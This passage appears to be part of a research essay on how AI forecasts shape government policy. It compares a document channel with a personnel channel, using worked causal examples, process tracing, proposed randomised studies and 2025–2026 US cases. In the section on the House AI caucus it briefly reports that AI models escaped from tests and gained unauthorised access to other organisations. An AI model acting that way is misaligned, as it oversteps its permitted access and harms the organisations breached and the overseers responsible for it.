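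FRI has set targets for increasing its prominent citations and shares its confidential case studies with its funders. Confidentiality is a reasonable explanation for the lack of public evidence, and advice on national security probably needs it, but it prevents outsiders from checking the cases. Think tanks cite research far more often than governments do, so a forecasting group could meet a citation target like FRI's by writing for think tanks, without reaching any more officials.

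The reply also says that forecasts from public prediction platforms are hard to cite in government reports because they don't come from the kinds of experts policymakers usually rely on. An official might check such a platform every week but cite a professor instead.

Epoch AI (2026) gave a fuller account of its influence, counting 107 notable mentions in media and reports in 2025, twice as many as in 2024. Its examples include a Federal Reserve note, an International Energy Agency report and "AI 2027". If Epoch's figures shaped "AI 2027", which Vance read, they may have influenced him even if he had never heard of Epoch.

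Some of the influence Epoch AI describes would leave no citation. Its staff briefed members of Congress at a conference, congressional aides in Washington and officials in the British government's AI directorate. It also did paid consulting for the UK AI Security Institute and the European Union's AI Office. According to Epoch AI's *Support us*, it can't always publish its work for governments on sensitive subjects.

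Epoch also makes no policy recommendations. It might estimate how many companies a computing-power threshold would cover, but it wouldn't say whether to adopt it. Without recommendations, no one can make the kind of comparison Cruz could make between Alstott's six recommendations and Biden's order.

Many of the people who praise Epoch in its report work at think tanks. Philip Fox of the KIRA Center described using Epoch's data on clusters of AI chips for a report on Germany's computing strategy, which informed conversations with senior German policymakers. Overton tracks citations between policy documents, so it could trace this chain if KIRA cited Epoch and a German ministry then cited KIRA, but it couldn't trace the conversations.

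Markus Anderljung, who directs policy research at GovAI, wrote that Epoch's work is among what he cites most. GovAI says its mission is to produce analysis and develop talent for institutions that lack expertise. One of Epoch's estimates could therefore reach a government through a GovAI paper or through someone GovAI trained, but only the paper could add to the estimate's citation count.

Luke Muehlhauser, who runs AI governance grantmaking at Coefficient Giving, said that the foundation's strategy depends heavily on AI timelines and that its timelines analysis often uses Epoch's numbers. The foundation, under its old name, paid for the first Horizon fellows. An estimate that persuades a funder to support more fellowships could change who works in government, even if the fellows never see it. No public evidence shows that Epoch's estimates have had this effect. Coefficient Giving is also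 Epoch's largest listed donor and gave it $22.7 million in October 2026, so Muehlhauser isn't a neutral judge of Epoch's usefulness.

Mentions and testimonials show that people read Epoch's work and find it useful, but not how many government decisions would have been different without it. Epoch doesn't claim to know that number.

### How counts can be too low or too high

Citation counts understate a forecast's influence when people absorb it before taking office, as the economist in the invented case did. Even if her memo had cited something, she would probably have chosen a newer source than a report she half remembered. *Powerful Predictions* observes that policy work can draw on forecasts without saying so, which makes their use hard to measure. FRI's chief executive says that forecasts of AI timelines play a huge role in people's career decisions, which is how the personnel channel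 begins. The reply gives no figures, but if the claim is even partly true, citation counts miss an important effect.

Citation counts can also miss a forecast's influence when the forecast reaches government through another report. A ministry that cites the International AI Safety Report may be relying on a forecast discussed in it, but the citation counts only toward the report.

Citation counts overstate a forecast's influence when officials cite it to support a decision they have already made. Andy Burnham had probably settled most of his position before he quoted the AI Security Institute's letter to a parliamentary committee. A database that indexed the transcript could still record the letter as a source, and the dates would seem to fit because the letter came before the transcript.

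Crediting personnel instead of documents can also be wrong. The economist's department might have set up its testing team without her, or hired her because it already wanted one. Like counting citations, counting the offices that employ someone whose views came from a forecast doesn't show what those offices would have done otherwise.

### An example with two channels

A diagram helps to separate these possibilities by showing two paths from forecast to policy. The forecast can affect policy through a decision-maker's reading of it, which is the document channel, or through a staff member's beliefs, which is the personnel channel. The reading and the beliefs are both mediators, meaning things through which a cause acts.

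"Citation" goes at the bottom of the diagram. Arrows lead to it from the decision-maker's reading and the staff member's beliefs. Another leads to it from the policy, because an official who has already decided may look for a source afterward. In the simplest version of the diagram, no arrow leads from the citation to the policy. The citation is a by-product, and whether it appears depends on the habits of whoever writes the document.

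Suppose a department is deciding whether to set up a team to test AI models. Let R be 1 if the director has read a particular forecast and 0 if she hasn't. Let S be 1 if someone on her staff arrived already holding the forecast's view, and 0 otherwise. The chance that the department sets up the team is:

chance = 0.10 + 0.05R + 0.20S + 0.15RS

| | No staff member holds the view | A staff member holds the view |
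|---|---|---|
| Director hasn't read the forecast | 10% | 30% |
| Director has read the forecast | 15% | 50% |

Reading a forecast has little effect by itself, perhaps because a worried director still needs someone to write a workable plan. If she has such a person, reading the forecast adds 20 percentage points instead of five.

Before publication nobody can have read the forecast, so the chance of R is zero. The chance of S is 0.1, because some people hold the same view for other reasons. Publication raises both chances to 0.4, and at first we can assume that they are independent. The chance of the policy changes as follows:

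before: 0.10 + (0.20 × 0.1) = 0.12

after: 0.10 + (0.05 × 0.4) + (0.20 × 0.4) + (0.15 × 0.4 × 0.4) = 0.224

The forecast has raised the chance of a testing team by 10.4 percentage points. If publication had changed only what directors read, the chance would have risen by 2.6 points, to 14.6%. If it had changed only the staff, the chance would have risen by 6.0 points, to 18%. These gains add up to 8.6 points. The other 1.8 points arise only when both change, because a director's reading raises the chance more with the new staff in place.

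Each channel's share of the total depends on the order in which we add them. If we add reading first, it gets 2.6 points and staffing gets the remaining 7.8. If we add staffing first, it gets 6.0 and reading gets 4.4. The document channel's share is therefore 25% in the first case and 42% in the second. We could divide the shared 1.8 points equally, but that would be a convention, and no further evidence could show that it was correct. Staffing contributes more in either order, but we can't give a single figure for each channel's share even though we know every number in this example.

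A citation count can't show even this much. Suppose that in 1,000 such departments after publication, every director who has read the forecast and sets up a team also cites it. Of the 400 directors who have read it, 116 set up teams, which produces 116 citations. The forecast is responsible for 104 extra teams, so the count looks accurate.

The citation count is roughly accurate only by luck, because two errors nearly cancel. If the forecast never deters a department from creating a team, 48 of the 116 teams counted would have existed without it. The count also omits 36 teams that exist because of the forecast but don't cite it, because it influenced only their staff. If only half of the directors cited their sources, the count would fall to 58, but the forecast's influence would be the same.

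Very different departments can also produce the same counts:

| What affects the decision | Teams that cite the forecast | Teams that don't | Extra teams due to the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading and staff, as above | 116 | 108 | 104 |
| Reading only, which raises the chance from 18% to 29% | 116 | 108 | 44 |
| Neither, with a 29% chance in every department | 116 | 174 | 0 |

Citation counts alone can't distinguish these three cases. Also counting the teams that don't cite the forecast would identify the case in which it had no effect. The other two would still look identical, even though staffing accounts for more than half of the forecast's influence in one and none in the other.

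Counting staff would also misjudge the forecast's influence. In the original example, 400 departments employ someone who holds the forecast's view, and 152 of them set up teams. Crediting the forecast with all 152 would overstate its influence by nearly half, because a quarter of those staff members would have held the view without the forecast, and some of the departments would have set up a team whatever their staff believed.

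In real offices, unlike in the example, reading and staffing are rarely independent. A staff member who believes a forecast may give it to the director, and a director who has read a forecast may hire people who agree with it. The diagram then needs arrows between the two mediators, because some of the forecast's influence passes through both.

### When an event moves both forecasts and policy

In the example, everything starts with the forecast, but in practice an event such as an AI accident can lead to both gloomier forecasts and new laws. The event is a confounder, a common cause that makes one of its effects look like the cause of the other.

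Suppose 50 of 100 countries have a serious AI incident. Forecasters publish an alarming forecast in 40 of those countries and in 10 of the other 50. Legislators ignore the forecasts, but 60% of the countries with an incident pass an AI law, compared with 10% of those without one. So 25 of the 50 countries with an alarming forecast pass a law, and only 10 of the 50 without a forecast do. Laws are two and a half times as common where there was a forecast, though no forecast had any effect. Among the countries that had an incident, the difference disappears, because 60% pass a law with or without a forecast.

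The AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in the US House of Representatives shows how hard this kind of correction is to make for a real decision. Its 26 founding members, seven of them Republicans, announced it on 19 November 2026. Smalley (2026), in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, reports that in their press release they attributed its creation to the Hugging Face break-in in July and Anthropic's later warning that its own models had also escaped from tests and gained unauthorised access to other organisations.

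The stated reason is believable, and Smalley's account mentions no published forecast. But Nathaniel Moran, one of the three co-chairs, was interested in AI safety before the incidents. He had introduced his AI reporting bill before OpenAI disclosed the break-in, and had taken part in the 2025 hearing at which Jack Clark gave his forecast. The incidents may well be why 25 colleagues joined him.

The members also had an electoral reason to join. According to the press release, polling around the midterm elections found that more than half of American voters considered AI a major issue and that 43% trusted neither party to manage it. A member could see the advantage of joining without ever having read a forecast or thought much about Hugging Face.

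A bill from another co-chair, George Whitesides, draws on both an event and something closer to a forecast. He and Pat Harrigan, a Republican, introduced it the month after the break-in. His office's press release, *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, cites the break-in, but the bill would monitor how well AI systems can do AI research by themselves. A break-in at another company doesn't obviously call for that monitoring, which makes more sense to someone who expects AI that does its own research to improve very quickly, as AI forecasts commonly do. But the press release also notes that the largest labs already use AI to run experiments and write code, so the sponsors' concern could have come from what the labs were doing.

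Progress in AI is a broader confounder than any single incident. More capable models cause more serious incidents, lead forecasters to predict earlier dates, and worry officials who try the models themselves. Comparing only countries or years with similar incidents would leave most of this confounding uncorrected.

Correcting for events can also remove some of a forecast's real influence. In the example of the 100 countries, setting the incidents aside was safe because legislators ignored the forecasts. But earlier warnings may have led Ted Lieu and other real legislators to see the Hugging Face break-in as more than an ordinary hack, and crediting the break-in alone would leave out that influence.

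## How to tell the two channels apart

A citation usually enters a policy document late, after officials have decided most of what the document will do. Evidence of why they made those decisions comes from earlier essays, drafts and emails, and from people's memories. Researchers can also run experiments in which they brief some offices but not others and compare what the two groups do next.

### Hoop tests and smoking guns

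Process tracing tests rival explanations of a single decision. The researcher lists the explanations, works out what evidence each would have left, and looks for it. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier 2011) sorts the tests by how much passing strengthens an explanation and how much failing weakens it.

A hoop test rules out an explanation if a condition it requires was not met. If Ian Hogarth, as chair of Britain's AI taskforce, persuaded the government to hold its 2023 summit, he must have taken the job before ministers decided to hold one. They had already decided when he took it, so that explanation fails. The claim that Ben Buchanan and his colleagues brought about the 2022 chip controls passes the same test, because they joined the White House in 2021. But so did many people who had nothing to do with chips, so passing the test is only weak evidence for the claim.

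Passing a smoking gun test strongly supports a hypothesis, while failing it matters much less. An example of such evidence would be a 2021 email in which a member of Buchanan's group proposes restricting a whole class of chips, gives the scaling laws as the reason, and includes a sentence that later appears in the rule. No such email is public, but that counts only slightly against the group's influence, because its members may have made their case in meetings.

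In a 2019 addendum, Collier recommends newer work that replaces pass and fail with probabilities. Suppose we start with a 50% chance that the group was decisive. If it was, its members were almost certainly in post early enough (98%, say), and if it wasn't, they might have been anyway (50%). Learning that they were in post raises the chance that the group was decisive only to 66%, but learning that they weren't would cut it to 4%. Now suppose a revealing email had a 20% chance of existing and surfacing if the group was decisive, and something similar had a 1% chance of turning up if it wasn't. Starting again from 50%, finding the email would raise the chance that the group was decisive to 95%, while not finding it would lower it only to 45%.

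Researchers who use process tracing to separate the channels need dated records of who believed what. If a forecast worked as a document, an official's position should change soon after she read it or was briefed on it, whereas if it worked through personnel, her first memo in the job should already contain the position. Researchers can be misled if they treat the channels as competing explanations and stop looking once they have found one. Collier's addendum points out that rival explanations can both be true. Both channels may have operated in the case of RAND's drafts and the officials who welcomed them.

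### Old essays, successive drafts, files and memories

The simplest way to date an official's belief is to find it in something they published before taking office, such as Buchanan's writing from 2020. If personnel matter most, officials' positions should resemble their earlier writing, whereas if documents matter most, officials who had never shown an interest in AI should take a position on it after a report reaches them.

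Most junior staff have published nothing, though, and people who hope for a government job may write cautiously. An essay also shows that its author held a view, but not where the view came from. Geoffrey Irving, for example, mentioned no forecast when he gave his reasons for joining the AI Security Institute. And an essay may reach ministers as a document before they hire its author, as Hogarth's probably did.

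Comparing drafts requires at least two dated versions and some record of who intervened between them. The comparison of RAND's testimony with Biden's 2023 order had neither. Researchers have more evidence about the executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, which lets the government examine powerful AI models before their release. Trump had declined to sign an earlier version on 21 May, and *The Washington Post* obtained a draft. According to GigaLaw's *Trump Signs Executive Order Giving Government Preview of AI Models*, the signed order is largely the same, but the government's preview shrank from 90 days to at most 30.

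WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* reports that AI companies and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had warned that 90 days would be too burdensome. A researcher can therefore link one number in the order to a few people and a period of less than two weeks. If a report had prompted the change, the new wording should have appeared soon after the report circulated, ideally with some unusual detail copied from it. If a change in personnel had prompted it, the new wording should have appeared when somebody joined or left the group of drafters.

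Drafts are better evidence of who won an argument over wording than of why an order was being written at all. Even the wording can be hard to attribute. WIRED found few substantive changes besides the shorter review, while Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) described the cancelled version as stricter and credited Sacks with keeping the scheme voluntary. Both accounts could be right if Sacks had won that point before the May draft. Both relied on anonymous sources, who may have had reasons to exaggerate someone's role.

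Researchers can use freedom-of-information requests to get the emails and drafts required for these methods. The Washington Examiner used one to learn who had hired Buchanan and on what terms. A researcher studying the document channel would request emails forwarding a forecast, the replies, and lists of briefings. One studying the personnel channel would request a new official's first memos and any notes on why the agency chose her.

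But American public records law has large gaps. It doesn't cover Congress, it lets agencies withhold drafts and internal advice, and it doesn't open Biden's White House records to requests until January 2030. The released files also overrepresent the document channel, because a search can find an attached report but not a conversation in a corridor.

Interviews can show what was said in conversation, but people tend to remember their own part best, so the evidence may be biased toward the personnel channel. Interviews are also a poor way to identify sources, as Weiss's team found with mental health officials. Asking an official to reconstruct a sequence of events ("what did you propose in your first month, and who objected?") will probably work better than asking what influenced her.

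It would be better still to ask people before the decision. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of more than 100 national security practitioners about the opportunities and risks of advanced AI, so people in this field will answer such questions. A survey that followed the same people into and out of government could show whether their expected dates for human-level AI changed before or after they took office, though they might still be unable to say which forecast had influenced them.

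### Randomised briefings and offices without fellows

Offices that agree to a briefing may already care about the subject. Randomising briefings solves this problem. Zelizer (2018), in *Legislating while Learning*, did this in an American state legislature with the help of a staffer for its Veterans Caucus. The study covered 76 legislators and 16 bills on veterans' affairs. Zelizer drew four bills at random for each legislator, and the staffer met the legislator to explain the problem each bill addressed, its cost and how it would change the law. All 76 agreed to a meeting, and the staffer briefed 74 in person.

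Each legislator was briefed on some bills and not others, so Zelizer could compare 304 legislator-bill pairs with a briefing to 912 without. Legislators cosponsored 13.5% of the bills they were briefed on and 8.1% of the others. One briefing was negative because the bill had drafting flaws, and it made legislators less likely to support the bill. The briefings worked best on legislators who were already inclined to agree.

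These veterans' bills were uncontroversial. Only one of the six that reached the floor got any votes against it, and politicians risk little by putting their names to such bills. AI bills have more opponents. Schiff and Schiff (2024) tested appeals about AI itself on state legislators, working with a think tank that emailed more than 7,300 legislative offices. The offices engaged with stories about AI's effects as much as with expert information. A vivid scenario might therefore get as much attention as a careful survey of researchers. However, the experiment measured clicks and interest in a webinar, not how legislators voted.

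If briefed offices act differently from the rest, the document channel works. If they don't, documents may have little influence, or the briefing may have been poor. Neither result is evidence about the personnel channel, because everyone in these experiments was already in office.

To test the personnel channel, a researcher could compare offices that received an AI fellow with similar offices that asked for one and got none. Both groups wanted help with AI, so prior interest is unlikely to explain a difference between them. If the offices with fellows did no more on AI than the others, it would be hard to argue that fellows carry forecasts into policy.

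A difference between the groups would be harder to interpret. Fellows with several offers probably choose the more powerful offices, which pass more bills anyway. A fellow also gives an office another capable worker, so it would write more AI bills even if the fellow had never read a forecast.

### What outlasted Biden's staff

The change of administration in January 2025 looks like a natural experiment. The people who had written Biden's AI policies left, while the reports they had read or written remained available to their successors. Policies that depended on the people should have lapsed, while those that depended on the documents should have been more likely to survive.

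Most of the people left government. Pirate Wires, a publication about technology and politics, looked up 35 former Biden staff who had worked on AI and found that most of the leading figures had gone to universities and think tanks, while some had joined AI companies. It describes them as waiting to write national policy again. Brookings' *Where do chief AI officers go after federal service?* (2026) studied 27 people who had led AI work in federal agencies and found that the job mostly reinforced the careers they already had.

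Junior specialists left too. According to Brookings, about a quarter of the government's AI job listings dated from 2024 or later, so many of the people hired were still on probation in February 2025 and were easy to dismiss. Former officials can still write reports and brief their successors from outside, as RAND's staff did in 2023. Some of the influence that once ran through personnel may therefore now run through documents.

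Trump revoked Biden's AI order, Executive Order 14110, within hours of taking office. But his budget office kept many of the structures the order had created or expanded, including chief AI officers and public inventories of how agencies use AI, as Brookings noted in a review of federal AI adoption.

The AI diffusion rule would have limited chip exports to most of the world. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the rule and told its staff not to enforce it. A year later, GAO, Congress's audit office, found in its decision *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that Commerce hadn't taken the steps needed to repeal the rule. It was still legally in effect, though nobody was enforcing it. Commerce planned to complete the repeal by the end of September 2026.

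The 2022 chip controls mostly survived. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), a law firm's review, records that the government restricted more AI chips in April 2025. In January 2026 the government loosened its policy on some advanced chips. It now considers licence applications for them case by case, rather than presuming refusal, if exporters meet conditions on security and testing. In May 2026 it reminded exporters that they still needed licences to sell advanced chips to Chinese companies.

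The US AI Safety Institute was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and still tests frontier models. In May 2026, Commerce announced new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). CAISI's leaders changed quickly. MeriTalk, citing *The Washington Post*, reports that the White House removed one director, Collin Burns, after realising he had worked for Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, took over in April and resigned three months later, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). In between, a senator wrote to the White House about reports that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings on frontier models (Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026)).

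CAISI's survival doesn't fit either channel neatly. An agency with a budget, working tests and contacts at the AI companies can carry on after its founders leave, even if their successors never read what persuaded the founders to set it up. DellaVigna and colleagues found similar inertia in American cities' letters to residents.

### Where the June 2026 order came from

The order Trump signed in June 2026 is harder to explain by either channel, because his administration had dismissed the people who favoured such policies and rejected their arguments. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, said the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled in its first year".

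PPC Land (2026) judged that the new scheme closely mirrored the Biden requirement. Both concern the most powerful models, but Biden's order identified them by computing power and made reporting compulsory. Under the new scheme, set out in *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), companies may choose to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using classified tests of their hacking ability. These tests measure what a model can already do, unlike a computing threshold.

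A change in personnel could explain the order if officials who took AI's dangers seriously had replaced those who didn't. There was some turnover of that kind. Sacks, who opposed federal regulation of AI, had left his post earlier in the year for an advisory council, and his colleague Sriram Krishnan was about to leave the White House, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026).

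But WIRED's sources credit the order's revival to Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, working with the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. Wiles, a political strategist, hadn't usually dealt with AI, and she and Bessent had been in office since January 2025. Vice President Vance had warned at a Paris summit in February 2025 that too much regulation could kill the AI industry, but by April 2026 he was telling the heads of the AI companies that new models threatened hospitals and water plants. When the same people change their position, new appointments can't be the main reason, though Sacks's departure may have made the change easier.

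Sacks also kept much of his influence. Fortune (2026) reported that he attended official briefings on the order the week Trump refused to sign it, and he joined the decisive meeting on 1 June by phone. Axios' source said that Sacks and Ryan Baasch, an official at the National Economic Council, had pushed for the clause saying that the scheme creates no licensing requirement. The two men affected the order's terms, but they moved it away from what people worried by AI forecasts tend to want.

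Some evidence supports the document channel, if "documents" is defined broadly. Ramkumar, Schwartz and Andrews (2026), in *How Anthropic's Mythos threw the White House AI strategy into chaos*, found that a White House briefing on the latest models had helped alarm Vance. The briefing covered what models could already do. Company executives came closer to forecasting when they told the administration that their models would only become more powerful and that it couldn't put off an order forever. The order cites no forecast or study, but that doesn't prove whether documents influenced it. Vance had read "AI 2027" about a year earlier, and no order followed then.

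The event is the strongest of the three explanations. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding flaws in software that the company gave it only to selected organisations. Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, soon called the heads of Wall Street banks to an urgent meeting about it. According to O'Brien's *Trump killed his own AI order* (2026), plans for a new directive followed the announcement.

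The order's contents fit this explanation as well as its timing does. It sets up a clearinghouse for finding and patching software flaws, speeds up the defence of government networks and tells prosecutors to pursue people who hack with AI. It doesn't mention biological weapons or AI that evades human control, both of which Biden's order covered. Officials working from a forecast of human-level AI would probably have worried about more than hacking. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* suggests that the Treasury leads the clearinghouse partly because Bessent had been so active, so an individual seems to have affected this part of the order too.

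The Daily Beast reports that officials knew of Mythos in February. If so, knowledge of the model may have mattered less than the alarm that followed its announcement. Earlier forecasts may also have prepared Vance to take the briefing seriously, and the public record can't rule that out.

The June order shows that an administration can adopt this kind of policy without Biden's staff once a model has frightened the banks. It doesn't show that those staff were unnecessary in 2022 and 2023, when no model had done anything comparable and someone had to argue for policy based on what they expected models to do. People whose views come from forecasts may matter mostly because they get governments to act earlier, and we can't test that with a policy adopted after the danger was visible.

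The text of the order is also a poor guide to what the government did next. Within two weeks, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposed export controls on Anthropic, which led the company to withdraw its Fable and Mythos models. Axios reported that this effectively created a licensing regime, which the order explicitly did not authorise.

### Why turnover is a weak test

On 20 January 2025 the president's aims changed along with the staff. Trump would almost certainly have revoked the order even if all of Biden's AI advisers had kept their jobs, because he wanted fewer rules for American AI companies. The order would probably have stayed under a new president who shared Biden's aims, even if that president's advisers had never read an AI forecast.

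The survival of the chip controls is no better evidence that documents influenced policy, because China hawks had their own reasons to keep the controls. A researcher who knew that Trump disliked regulating American AI companies and distrusted China could have predicted both results without considering either channel.

Turnover is more informative when one official leaves and the president stays, but most such departures have causes connected to policy. The White House removed Burns because of his former employer, and Sacks gave up his post the same year Mythos arrived. *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Trump gave the AI portfolio to Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, along with a task force that has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities. If policy changes next spring, it will be hard to tell whether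 Clayton or the report caused the change, because both will be new.

Fixed-term postings are a better source of departures because an IPA assignment normally ends on a date the agency agreed to before anyone knew what would be happening in AI by then. If an office's work on AI changed direction whenever such a posting expired, and not in the months before, that would be good evidence for the personnel channel. But agencies are more likely to extend the postings of people they listen to, so researchers should use the original end date even if the person stayed longer.

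### A study that could separate the channels

The most informative study that seems feasible would use the several offers that most Horizon fellows receive. A fellow who likes two offers from Congress about equally could choose between them by coin toss, and the office she didn't join would be the comparison group. Because both offices made her an offer, neither their interest in AI nor her talent could explain a later difference between them.

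Each fellow would state in her application when she expects human-level AI and what persuaded her. Her answers would help distinguish the effect of a view based on forecasts from the effect of an additional staff member. If fellows who got their views from forecasts changed their offices no more than other fellows did, little of the change could be credited to the forecasts. This comparison would be weaker evidence than the coin toss, because fellows who read forecasts may differ from the others in other ways.

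The researchers would also choose half of the pairs at random and brief both offices in each on the same published forecast. Some offices would then have only a fellow, some only a briefing, some both and some neither. If documents mattered most, the briefed offices would change with or without a fellow, and if personnel did, the offices with fellows would change with or without a briefing.

The main outcome would be whether, within a year, the office introduced or cosponsored a measure that makes sense only if AI will soon be much more capable, such as a requirement to test for loss of control. Readers who didn't know which offices had fellows would judge this from the text of each measure. The researchers would also ask each office's legislative director for a forecast at the start and end of the study, to see whether beliefs changed even in offices that backed no such measure.

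The main difficulty is sample size. If 30 fellows a year took part for three years, there would be 90 offices with a fellow and 90 without. If 20% of the offices without a fellow took such an action, about 39% of the offices with one would have to do so for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect. The study would usually miss an effect of ten percentage points, roughly the size that Hjort and colleagues found in Brazil. Its estimate of whether a fellow and a briefing reinforce each other would have a margin of error twice as wide as that of its estimate for fellows alone.

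Zelizer's design could partly solve this problem for the briefings. If each office were briefed on some AI bills and not others, 180 offices and ten bills would give 1,800 decisions to compare. This wouldn't work for fellows, because they can't be present for one bill and absent for the next.

Some offices that lose the toss will hire another AI specialist, which would make fellows look less effective than they are. If programmes refuse to leave placements to chance, they could still give researchers the lists of offers that fellows turned down, to compare the chosen office with the rejected ones. Fellows' preference for powerful offices would bias that comparison, but the researchers could measure the bias by checking how much each office had done on AI before the fellow arrived.
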